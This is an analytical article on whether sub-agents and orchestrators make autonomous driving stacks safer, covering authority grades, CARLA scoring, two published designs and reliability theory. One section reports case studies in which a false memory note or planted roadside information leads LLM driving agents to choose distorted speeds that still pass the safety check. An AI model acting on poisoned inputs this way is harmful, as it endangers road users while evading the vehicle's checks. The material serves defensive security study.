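# Sub-Agents and Orchestrators in Autonomous Driving: When They Help and When They Add Failures

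## What a driving stack is, and what a sub-agent or orchestrator adds to it

A driving stack is the chain of software that turns an autonomous vehicle's sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. The same components run in the same order many times a second, whatever the road looks like. Developers now propose adding optional agents to this fixed sequence. A language model might interpret an unusual scene, a monitor might check the health of the sensors, and an orchestrator might decide which of several components handles the next few seconds of driving. People in the field disagree about whether such agents make driving better or safer. The natural comparison is with the base stack, which is the driving stack with every optional agent switched off.

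### From sensors to actuators

Autoware, a driving stack used on real vehicles and in research, is a convenient example because it is open source. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) divides it into four stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into a world model, which describes where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Planning uses the world model to compute a trajectory, a list of waypoints that each have a position, a heading and a speed. Control converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration. The fourth stage is the vehicle or a simulator, and its measured position and speed go back to perception. Control also reads the vehicle's state directly, in a shorter feedback loop, and corrects its commands every 0.03 seconds by default.

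The stages of a driving stack run at different rates. On the full-size test vehicle in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025), the lidar (a laser scanner) delivers 10 scans a second and the cameras deliver 42 to 120 frames. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which localisation has a deadline of 20 milliseconds, object detection and tracking run every 100 milliseconds, and control runs every 30 milliseconds. Control therefore runs about three times for each update on the surrounding traffic.

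The whole process takes longer than you would expect from the timers. He and Shi measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on their vehicle, including 369 spent passing messages between programs. Their replacement for the message system cut the total to 290 milliseconds. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels 1.79 metres every 100 milliseconds, so with the original delay it would travel a little over nine metres before reaching a decision.

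A slow component does less harm if the fast loop never waits for it. *Beyond Planning* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale in simulation. Perception takes about 16 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle, and the fast control path takes under half a millisecond. With perception slowed to five updates a second, driving collapsed when the car held each command until the next update, but barely got worse when the fast path kept making corrections between updates.

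*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from modular pipelines to end-to-end models. In a modular pipeline, a perception error grows as it passes through later stages. An end-to-end model has no clearly separate stages. One network maps sensor data to a trajectory, and it is hard to see why it produced that trajectory. Either kind can serve as a base stack.

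Three terms from safety engineering come up often. The operational design domain is the stated set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer built the system for. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. Autoware has an emergency stop for this that uses dead reckoning (estimating position from the vehicle's own motion). Yano and Azumi note that parts of localisation, planning and control are duplicated to support it, with some copies on a second computer. Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), defined in the standard ISO 26262, run from A to D according to how severe a hazard is, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Level D requires the most rigorous development and testing.

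### What makes a component an agent

A lane detector is a module that takes a fixed kind of input, does the same computation each cycle and passes on the result. An agent works on a task. For example, the driving agent in *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving agents, wakes up, combines what it observes with what it has kept from earlier, calls tools over several turns if needed, and ends the session. A to-do board carries unfinished work over to the next session. The agent can also schedule its own next wake-up, so the timing of its reasoning is part of its behaviour, whereas a timer or an incoming message determines when a module runs.

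Many of the proposed agents are built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Here it is used to describe or judge traffic scenes. A VLM that answers one question per image and keeps no memory is a module rather than an agent, however large it is.

In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) argue that agency is a separate scale from driving automation, not a further level of it. The automation scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and measures how much of the driving the vehicle does without a human. They define agency as the capacity to interpret or form goals, weigh alternatives under uncertainty, coordinate with people and machines, adapt, and use outside tools. They sketch five levels of agency. Basic cruise control and automatic emergency braking are at Level 0,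 traffic-aware rerouting is at 1, a car that can act on "take me to a quiet place" is at 2, one that explains a detour and offers alternatives is at 3, and one that books its own repairs and reports road damage to the city is at 4. A driverless taxi that accepts only an address is therefore high on automation and low on agency, while a human-driven car with a capable assistant in the dashboard is the reverse.

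The separation seems right, and it means that adding an agent to a car does not by itself reduce the supervision the car needs. The agency ladder is less useful for judging safety. Yu and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and it gives more weight to conversation with passengers. A level 0 component connected to the brakes might endanger people at a junction, whereas a level 4 agent that can only book repairs does not.

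### Sub-agents, orchestrators and other uses of "multi-agent"

A sub-agent reasons over several steps, keeps state or uses tools to do a task that another component assigns it. An orchestrator decides which other components do which tasks, when they do them, and which output the vehicle uses. It may be a language model or ordinary code.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coded orchestrator. Every five control steps, a small VLM proposes driving tasks, such as passing an obstacle or giving way to an emergency vehicle. The orchestrator runs at every step. Before starting a task, it matches the proposal to objects the sensors have observed, and checks that a suitable driving skill exists and that no other task already controls the steering or speed. The driving model may keep steering while the skill sets the speed, and a safety filter checks the combined command. If the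 VLM stops mentioning an obstacle when the car is halfway round it, the orchestrator still finishes the manoeuvre because its code keeps track of the task. The VLM is barely a sub-agent by the definition above. The boundary is not sharp, and published systems fall on both sides of it.

Other designs use a weighted vote. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an arbiter weighs the recommendations of four sub-agents for safety, situation, planning and behaviour. The safety agent starts with a weight of 2.5 and the behaviour agent with 0.8, and a label of ASIL D carries a multiplier of 2. The paper takes this label from ISO 26262 but not the process behind it, in which a component earns its level through the way engineers develop and test it. The paper presents its weights as design assumptions. Some architectures have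 no separate orchestrator. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), for example, uses a fixed hierarchy of a Personal Agent and a Driving Strategy Agent.

The word "multi-agent" has other meanings in this literature. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) calls driving a multi-agent activity because cars, cyclists and pedestrians respond to one another. Elsewhere the word refers to several vehicles that exchange messages, for example to agree on the order in which they merge. Cooperation between vehicles raises problems such as radio links and trust between manufacturers, and is a different subject from how a single vehicle divides up its work.

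### Four grades of authority

Authority is what a component's output may do to the vehicle. It comes in four grades: inform, propose, restrict and command.

A component that may inform supplies a fact. For example, when a Waymo robotaxi reaches road works with an odd arrangement of cones, it can ask a remote employee which lane the cones close, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The car adds the answer to its picture of the scene and decides what to do. A component that may propose suggests an action. In the most complicated scenes, the same employee can suggest a path, which the car evaluates and may reject.

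A component that is allowed only to restrict can only remove options. The stop veto in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* comes close to this. If any sub-agent with an ASIL C or D label recommends stopping with enough confidence, the car stops at once, whatever the others recommend. But a sudden stop is also an action, and it risks a collision if another driver is close behind.

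A component with authority to command the vehicle determines what it does. At most, a proposed action must first pass a safety check, which is a fixed, rule-based test, before it reaches the controls. The agent in *VehicleArena* has this authority in simulation, where it sets target speeds, brakes, changes lanes and chooses the turn at a junction.

The grades are easy to tell apart on paper, but people disagree about how to apply them, and the best-known dispute is over Waymo's remote staff. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these staff give advice which the system can use or reject. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver, even without an accelerator pedal. He suggests that a Waymo car might count as SAE Level 2, where a human supervises, for the few tens of seconds in which it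 asks for help. It would help to know how often the car rejects advice and why, because a stack that accepts every proposal has in effect handed command to whoever makes the proposals.

### The officer at the red light

Suppose a car reaches road works where the signal is red and a police officer is waving traffic through. Its base stack detects a red light, some cones and a pedestrian near the lane. The stack's rule for red lights has no exception for officers, so the car stops at the line and waits. After a while it may request remote help, if available, or classify the situation as one it cannot handle and stay stopped. An optional sub-agent, a scene interpreter built on a VLM, could identify what the officer's gesture means and pass that to the planner.

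| Authority | What the interpreter's output does | If it misreads the gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Adds "the officer is waving this lane through" to the scene description. The car moves only if the planner has a rule about officers. | The planner applies a sound rule to a false fact. |
| Propose | Suggests crossing the line slowly behind the car ahead. The planner may refuse. | The planner has to catch the mistake from its own view of the traffic. |
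| Restrict | Cannot release the car from the red light. It could hold the car at a green light if the officer raises a palm. | The car waits, or brakes, for no reason. |
| Command | Moves the car across the line, subject only to the safety check. | The car enters the junction against cross traffic unless the safety check detects a collision coming. |

The safety check can test whether the path is clear, but not whether the officer meant this car. If the check never allows crossing on red, it stops the car even when the officer has directed it to cross, and the interpreter is useless however accurate it is. If the check allows an exception based on the interpreter's output, that output is the only basis for the exception. The interpreter sub-agent is therefore most useful where the rest of the stack is least able to check it.

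The evidence here on how well VLMs read such gestures is old. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three small models on eight short videos of one actor gesturing indoors. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while captions by human drivers scored 0.70. These scores are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger. In two of the videos, the actor tells the viewer to stop and other vehicles to go, and a car that took the signal to go as meant for it would drive into the junction.

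The model's speed matters less here because the car is stopped, so an extra second of processing only delays it by a second. At 40 miles an hour, the car would travel 18 metres in that time. The answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives, since the officer may change the signal while the model is still processing the last one.

The example's base stack is simpler than the best ones on the road. Waymo lists obeying a crossing guard as a common situation that its cars handle on their own. Its cars also treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, though Waymo told California's utilities regulator that the cars may first request confirmation from a remote helper.

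### In production and in research

The cabin assistant is one of two forms of delegation in commercial use. In *How to Build In-Vehicle AI Agents with NVIDIA*, NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, acknowledges that most cars on the road still have assistants with a fixed command-and-response pattern. Newer assistants have an orchestrator, memory and tools such as navigation, and are meant to respond within half a second. NVIDIA's designs put the assistant on a separate computer or isolate it from the driving software on a shared one, so it can talk about the driving without interfering with it if the isolation holds.

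The other is the remote human helper, who does roughly the job of a sub-agent. The car sends a question, and a person works through it and sends back an answer. Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 such staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, with a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to centres abroad. These staff do not steer the cars. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident in which a police officer had to get in and move the car by hand.

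The published results for orchestrators that divide up the driving itself, such as ROSE-Drive and the four voting sub-agents, come from simulation. The more informative experiments are closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what it encounters next. An open-loop test compares the system's output with recorded data, so a small steering error can't grow into a large one.

The usual result of a closed-loop test in the simulator CARLA is the driving score (DS), from 0 to 100. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* the score for a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and

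P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ).

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian gets 100 × 1/2 = 50, the same as a car that commits no infractions but gets stuck halfway. Because DS combines safety and progress, a higher DS alone does not show which of them improved.

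These rules list no exception for a human directing traffic, so a car that correctly obeys the officer's wave and completes the route scores only 100/1.4, or about 71. If the car waits at the line for 180 simulated seconds instead, the run ends as blocked and the car gets credit only for the distance it has covered.

Scores from different versions can't be compared either. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a further penalty, so the score shrank exponentially as infractions added up. Competitors found they could score higher by ending a route early than by finishing it. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 and advises against comparing results from before and after the change.

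## Design arguments for and against an orchestrator in the vehicle

The case for or against an orchestrator that helps with the driving rests mostly on design arguments so far, and two recent designs differ on whether to include one. Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu leave it out in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (December 2025) because they think it would give attackers another target without adding any security. Mehdi Azarafza and colleagues build their whole system around one in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (August 2026).

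### Two agents and a fixed check

Eslami and Yu divide the reasoning between two agents. The Personal Agent talks to the people in the car, stores their preferences and queries outside services such as map servers and charging networks. It outputs a description of what the passenger wants, without specifying manoeuvres. The Driving Strategy Agent combines this description with summaries from perception, traffic conditions and traffic rules. It compares possible actions and proposes one, such as a lane change, a following distance or a route.

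Every proposal then goes to a safety check that has no memory and does no reasoning. It applies fixed rules on collision distance, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), road geometry and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, return it for revision or substitute a more cautious one. Nothing reaches the ordinary planner without passing through this check. In the four grades of authority, the Personal Agent informs, the Driving Strategy Agent proposes and the check restricts, although substituting a different plan goes somewhat beyond restricting. The roles are divided so that no single component can do all three of interpreting the passenger's wishes, choosing a manoeuvre and approving it.

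The design has room for three optional sub-agents. Each belongs to one of the two main agents, so it gains no authority of its own:

- A health monitor, under the Driving Strategy Agent, looks for faults and supplies limits for driving in a degraded state.
- A scene interpreter, also under the Driving Strategy Agent, turns perception's summaries into descriptions that the agent can reason about.
- An infrastructure sub-agent, under the Personal Agent, handles messages from traffic authorities, road equipment and cooperating fleets. It passes them on as context or as changes to the passenger's stated goals.

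Two of these placements seem doubtful. The scene interpreter works from structured summaries rather than camera images. At the road works, the base stack detected the police officer only as a pedestrian, so the officer's gesture would already be missing when the interpreter received the scene. The infrastructure sub-agent's placement is doubtful because a lane closure has nothing to do with what the passenger wants, and the Driving Strategy Agent also receives road messages directly. The same closure can therefore arrive through two channels, and some component has to decide which version to use if they disagree.

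### The case against a separate orchestrator

Eslami and Yu rest their rejection on three premises:

1. Fixed communication paths, and the hierarchy between the two agents, already do the coordinating.
2. A standalone orchestrator would have high privileges and would enlarge the attack surface, meaning the set of points where an attacker can interfere.
3. It would offer no additional security benefit.

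If all three hold, the orchestrator is pure cost.

The claim about the attack surface is the easiest to accept, because a component that assigns work to all the others is a valuable target. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) adds that splitting work among agents creates a communication channel between them and makes it harder to trace behaviour to any one component. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, included insecure communication between agents, abuse of privileges and cascading failures in its top ten agent threats, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025). But every extra agent brings these problems, including the split between a Personal Agent and a Driving Strategy Agent, which Eslami and Yu accept because it contains failures. How much an orchestrator adds to them depends on its design.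 A language model that reads free text from all the other components is far more exposed than a short program that passes fixed-format messages in a fixed order.

Eslami and Yu's claim that an orchestrator has no security benefit is harder to defend, and they mostly abandon it later in the same paper. Their design recommendations allow a minimal coordinator that enforces message order and checks where information came from, which they say improves governance "without enlarging the attack surface". Their objection therefore applies only to a more capable, agentic orchestrator, which adds delay, complexity and vulnerability and needs a fallback for when it fails.

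Work on general software lists more benefits. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts validation, monitoring and recovery in the orchestration layer. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the orchestrator can reduce a suspicious agent's permissions, ask for human review, send its work elsewhere or isolate it. Office software can usually wait while someone investigates, but a moving car can isolate its Driving Strategy Agent only if a base stack can immediately drive without it.

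The remaining claim, that fixed paths already do the coordinating, is true, but the coordinating role still exists. In Eslami and Yu's design, the order of messages determines which component acts first. The Driving Strategy Agent decides when to consult its health monitor and scene interpreter and how much weight to give them. The safety check determines whether the agent's proposal or a substitute reaches the planner. Together, these three parts do an orchestrator's whole job. Yu and colleagues, including Eslami, write that agency arises from "the coordinated orchestration" of a vehicle's components.

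Spreading coordination across components prevents an attacker who corrupts one of them from controlling all of it. But engineers then have no single place to inspect the rules, and no component is responsible for some decisions. For example, Eslami and Yu suggest lowering the agents' level of agency when the vehicle is under attack or degraded, and warn that an attacker might trigger this on purpose. Some component has to decide when to lower it, and a compromised agent cannot be relied on to detect that it is compromised.

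Carmakers already use explicit orchestrators in the cabin. Electrek's *Rivian rolls out ‘Hey Rivian’ AI assistant with full vehicle control* describes a production assistant that combines language models with an orchestration layer and can operate core vehicle functions. Rivian says an in-house agentic framework lets the assistant handle more than one thing at a time. The assistant's role is roughly that of the Personal Agent, so a real Personal Agent may well contain an orchestrator.

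A later paper gives a mathematical reason to take hidden coordination seriously. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse a control loop in which an agent can tune the controller, switch between controllers and add delay. In their simulation, the stability margin is

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T.

Here γ is the rate at which a disturbance dies out if nothing else changes. The other terms reduce this margin. In them, ρ is the speed of tuning, τ is the total delay and T is the average time between switches, while L, β and ν measure how sensitive the system is to each. If λ is above zero, disturbances provably die out. The general version adds terms for changing goals and rearranging components.

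In the simulation, γ is 0.609. With slow tuning, a 0.03-second delay, and a switch every 4 seconds, λ is +0.217 and the system settles. With fast tuning, a 0.2-second delay, and a switch every 0.4 seconds, λ is −4.662 and the system diverges, although each controller is stable when it runs alone.

With the same constants, an agent that tunes at a rate of 0.5 uses 0.40 of the 0.609 margin, and another that switches every 2.5 seconds uses 0.32. Either agent alone would stay within the margin, but together they exceed it. When different agents control the tuning rate and the switching interval, no single agent can verify the condition, and Eslami and Yu conclude that the agents need either a shared budget or a supervisor.

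This is an argument for coordination more than for an agentic orchestrator. Engineers could coordinate the agents without one by fixing each agent's share of the budget in advance, or by adding a rule that blocks a switch until the case for it passes a threshold. Such a rule guarantees a minimum time between switches. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a negative λ removes the guarantee of stability but doesn't prove that the system is unstable. The simulation also used a system with two state variables rather than a car, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to estimate for a language model.

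### Plans that are physically safe but serve the wrong goal

Without an orchestrator, the vehicle relies more on its safety check. Eslami and Yu describe how each of fifteen threats could produce a plan that passes the check. The rules test whether a plan is physically safe and legal, but a safe and legal plan can still serve a goal that nobody in the car has.

They demonstrate this with Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. In one case study, the Personal Agent's memory contained a false note about a speed restriction. Across eight driving scenarios, the Driving Strategy Agent's target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, and all of them passed the check. In another case study, the false information came from the roadside. Target speeds fell from about 90 to 36 km/h in one scenario and from 45 to 9 km/h on a residential road, and these also passed the check.

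The set-up almost guaranteed the approvals, because the check tested only physical limits and slower driving stays within them. The slow plans are also hard to call safe, since a car doing 36 km/h where everyone else is doing 90 endangers the traffic behind it. Still, the case studies show that one false sentence can change the behaviour of both agents, at least with this older model.

Better fixed rules would catch some of this. A check could compare the target speed with the surrounding traffic, and Eslami and Yu recommend testing road information for consistency over time, across sensors and against the map. But such a rule would probably accept 60 km/h on an 80 km/h road, even if the passenger had asked to hurry. The check receives only the two agents' restatement of the goal, so it cannot compare that restatement with the passenger's original request.

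An agentic safety monitor could make that comparison, but Eslami and Yu leave it out too. This time their reason is that it falls outside the scope of a paper about risks, though they call it an important direction for research. In their recommendations, they accept an optional monitor that tests whether proposals fit the scene, recent history and expected behaviour. It would have restricted authority and isolated memory and tools. Its output would feed into the safety check without overriding it, and if the monitor failed, the car would fall back on the fixed rules. This concession seems more important than the one about orchestrators because the monitor targets the failure in their case studies.

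*CyberLLM* (2026), a design for responding to cyberattacks on vehicles, uses a version of this arrangement. An action goes ahead only if a fixed table and an AI judge both allow it. The judge can therefore block an action the table permits, but can't override the table when it forbids one. The judge is separate from the components that scan the data and make decisions, so manipulating them does not automatically corrupt it. A similar judge for driving plans could send an unexplained 40 km/h plan back for revision. It would sometimes reject good plans too, so the car would need a safe default while it waits. The judge would also need its own source of information, because if it read the same false memory, it would probably approve the same slow plan.

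### What the severity ratings measure

Eslami and Yu also rate the fifteen threats, which come from an earlier OWASP list, from 1 to 4 on each of four dimensions: the threat's effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the vehicle's goals. They then add the four ratings. Totals of 4 to 7 count as low, 8 to 10 as medium, 11 to 13 as high and 14 to 16 as critical. They repeat this for manual and autonomous driving at three levels of agency, which gives 90 totals.

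Memory poisoning means planting false information in an agent's memory. At high agency, it scores 12 in a manually driven car, with a 3 on every dimension. It scores 15 in an autonomous car, where every rating except difficulty of detection rises to 4. The higher safety rating makes sense, since no driver is there to ignore a bad suggestion. The reason for the higher persistence rating is less clear, since the memory is the same in both cars, but it may be that a driver would notice the problem and correct it.

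Two of the 90 totals don't match their ratings, and one of these errors changes the category. Unexpected code execution in a manually driven car with high agency has ratings of 4, 3, 4 and 3, which add up to 14 and make it critical, but the printed total is 13. Eslami and Yu also write that autonomous operation amplifies every threat category, but in their tables the score for overwhelming the human with requests falls from 8 in a manually driven car to 7 in an autonomous one at medium and high agency, and the score for manipulation of the human stays the same. The tables are more plausible, because a car that drives itself has less need to ask a person for input.

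A bigger problem is that the sum can understate a serious safety threat. A threat with the worst possible safety rating and a 1 on everything else totals 7 and counts as low, while a threat with a 2 on everything totals 8 and counts as medium. The totals also aren't estimates of risk, because none of the four dimensions measures how likely an attack is. Ratings like these record what two specialists worry about and in what order, which is useful for deciding what to test first. They can't settle the argument about orchestrators, because all six tables assume the same architecture and none compares it with a version that has an orchestrator.

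### An orchestrator with weights and a veto

Azarafza and colleagues give four agents the same description of the scene and have each recommend an action. The Safety Agent estimates time to collision and applies about 100 driving rules. The Situation Agent checks whether conditions are within the operational design domain. The Planning Agent chooses turns and a target speed, and the Behavior Agent is responsible for comfort. An orchestrator resolves conflicts between their recommendations and produces the final steering and speed commands.

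Language models helped write the driving rules and improve one of the controllers, but they do not run while the car is driving. The orchestrator is a fixed procedure, which makes it close to the minimal coordinator that Eslami and Yu accept, so the two designs are less opposed than they first appear.

Each agent's weight is its base weight, multiplied by a number for its ASIL label, by its confidence, and by a bonus of 1.3 if it wins a conflict. At full confidence and without the bonus, the weights are:

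| Agent | ASIL label | Base weight × multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | D | 2.5 × 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Situation | C | 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Planning | B | 1.2 × 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Behavior | A | 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the orchestrator sums the weights on each side, the other three agents can outweigh the seemingly dominant Safety Agent because their weights add up to 4.49. With those three at full confidence, this happens once the Safety Agent's confidence drops below about 0.90, or about 0.69 with the conflict bonus. Averaging would cause a different problem. If the Safety Agent recommends 20 km/h and the other three recommend 50, the weighted average is about 34 km/h, which no agent recommended and which is well above the speed the Safety Agent rated as safe.

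Protection therefore depends on the stop veto, which only the Safety Agent and the Situation Agent hold. The veto covers stopping but not slowing down or steering away. Like the weights, it depends on each agent's confidence. If heavy rain makes the Safety Agent less certain, its weight shrinks and its confidence may also fall below the veto threshold.

The published formulas also leave a gap in the rule for a safe stop, on which the whole design relies. When an obstacle is closer than the emergency braking distance, the Safety Agent raises its collision risk to at least 0.9. A safe stop requires a risk above 0.9, so the distance rule can't trigger one by itself. A separate formula combines collision risk with sensor faults and other factors. If collision risk is 0.9 and nothing else is wrong, the combined value is 0.45, which only puts the car in "degraded operation". The gap could be a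 misprint, and a short time to collision may raise the risk further.

All four agents also use the same perception state. If the object detector misses a pedestrian, all four can confidently recommend driving on, and neither the weights nor the veto will help. This is a common-cause failure, in which components fail together because they share an input.

The ASIL labels don't prevent it, because the design uses them without the development process that ASIL ratings require. Azarafza and colleagues based their design assumptions on recommendations from language models and human review. Labelling the Safety Agent ASIL D does not make it dependable, and it can't be more dependable than the detector that supplies its facts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, argues more broadly that the field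 is producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them. A weighted vote among labelled agents is a fair example of a mechanism that lacks this theory.

The experiments in CARLA don't test the orchestrator. Azarafza and colleagues trained a controller to steer through curves, using four versions of its reward function (the formula that scores its driving during training). They wrote the first version without a language model's advice and revised it three times using suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first revision made the controller worse overall because the new penalties were large enough to discourage progress.

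The final version did better, with a median lane error of 0.063 over the last 200 training episodes, against 0.073 to 0.078 for the other three. It also drove further through curves, with a median of 160 steps per episode against 113 for the original. Its steering changed direction slightly more often than the original's, at 45% against 43%, though the original's figure comes from much less driving in curves. These are modest gains for one controller, measured during training. Azarafza and colleagues report no collision rates and no runs with the orchestrator switched off, so the results are not evidence that the weights, the veto or the four agents make the car safer.

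## Reliability theory: when an added component lowers risk

Neither Eslami and Yu nor Azarafza and colleagues measured how often a car crashes with its agents switched on and off. Reliability theory shows what those crash rates depend on, but not what they are. The simplest case is an agent that can intervene by blocking or replacing the base stack's plan before the car carries it out. It prevents harm when it corrects a bad plan, but it can cause harm when it interferes with a good one.

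### The break-even condition

Whether the agent helps depends on four probabilities:

- p is the chance that the base stack's plan is harmful.
- d is the share of harmful plans that the agent corrects.
- f is the share of safe plans on which the agent intervenes needlessly.
- h is the chance that a needless intervention does as much harm as a harmful plan.

Without the agent, the risk per plan is p. With the agent, the base stack can still produce a harmful plan that the agent misses, which has a probability of p(1 − d). The base stack can also produce a safe plan that the agent spoils, which has a probability of (1 − p)fh. The new risk is the sum,

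p(1 − d) + (1 − p)fh,

and it is lower than p only if

pd > (1 − p)fh.

Suppose the base stack produces 10 harmful plans per million (p = 0.00001), the agent corrects nine in ten of those (d = 0.9), and one needless intervention in a hundred does harm (h = 0.01). If the agent intervenes on one safe plan in a thousand (f = 0.001), it prevents 9 harms per million plans and causes 10, so the risk rises from 10 per million to 11. At f = 0.0005, it causes 5, and the risk falls to 6 per million. The break-even value of f is about 0.0009.

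An agent that catches 90% of harmful plans but interferes with 0.1% of safe ones makes this car slightly more dangerous, because safe plans outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one.

A better base stack needs an agent that intervenes less. With d and h unchanged:

| Harms per million plans, base stack alone | Break-even f | Harms per million plans with the agent, at f = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
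| 100 | 0.009 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.00009 | 5.1 |

The same agent cuts risk by 85% in the worst of these stacks but multiplies it by five in the best one. A good result on a weak research stack is therefore poor evidence that the agent would make a production car safer.

The condition also limits the agent to 1/h needless interventions for each useful one, which is 100 in the example but only 10 if h is 0.1. Slowing a little on an empty road has a very small h, while an emergency stop with a lorry close behind has a large one. Restricting an agent to mild actions therefore allows it more needless interventions. Runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted controller takes over when a complex one leaves its safe limits, is one way to keep h low.

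The formula assumes that a corrected plan is harmless. If a fifth of the corrected plans still end in harm, the effective d falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the break-even f from 0.0009 to 0.00072. The formula also assumes that all harms are equally severe, that the agent adds no delay, and that it leaves p unchanged. The last two assumptions are doubtful for a language model in a moving car.

### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

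When components are in series, the system works only if every component works, so their success rates multiply. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, applies this to a chain of language-model steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of ten succeeds 90.4% of the time and a chain of 100 only 36.6%. When components are in parallel, the system fails only if every component fails, so their failure rates multiply. Two components that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million.

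An agent that can intervene is in parallel with the base stack when the plan is harmful, because harm follows only if both fail. It is in series when the plan is safe, because either one can then cause a bad outcome. People who call an added agent an extra layer of safety are usually considering only the parallel case.

Multiplying also requires independence, meaning that the failure of one component does not change the probability that the other has failed. Without independence, the chance that both fail is the chance that the base stack fails times the chance that the agent fails *given that the base stack already has*, which is 1 − d. An agent that detects 99% of hazards in a general test does not necessarily have a d of 0.99, since the base stack's failures may be concentrated in the 1% that the agent misses. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001)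 treats the likelihood of defensive code failing at the same time as the component it guards as the main question about such code.

Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five models, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only 0.11% of the time. The calculation assumes independent errors, which they justify by giving each model call a different random seed and sampling temperature. This justification seems weak, because a new seed changes the wording of an answer and sometimes its content, but can't remove an error that the models learned in training.

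### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The classic test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification but could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

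Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations.

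Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment. The shared faults they had examined at that stage all involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university doesn't explain them either.

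Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual process and too little testing. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA experiment with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran that test on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

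The reply seems to settle the narrow question, which was the only one Knight and Leveson claimed to answer. Voting still reduced failures. Their programs failed on average 700 times in a million, while votes of three failed 40 times, or about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, votes of three would have failed about once in a million.

Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents from five software systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs made the same mistake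 of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required.

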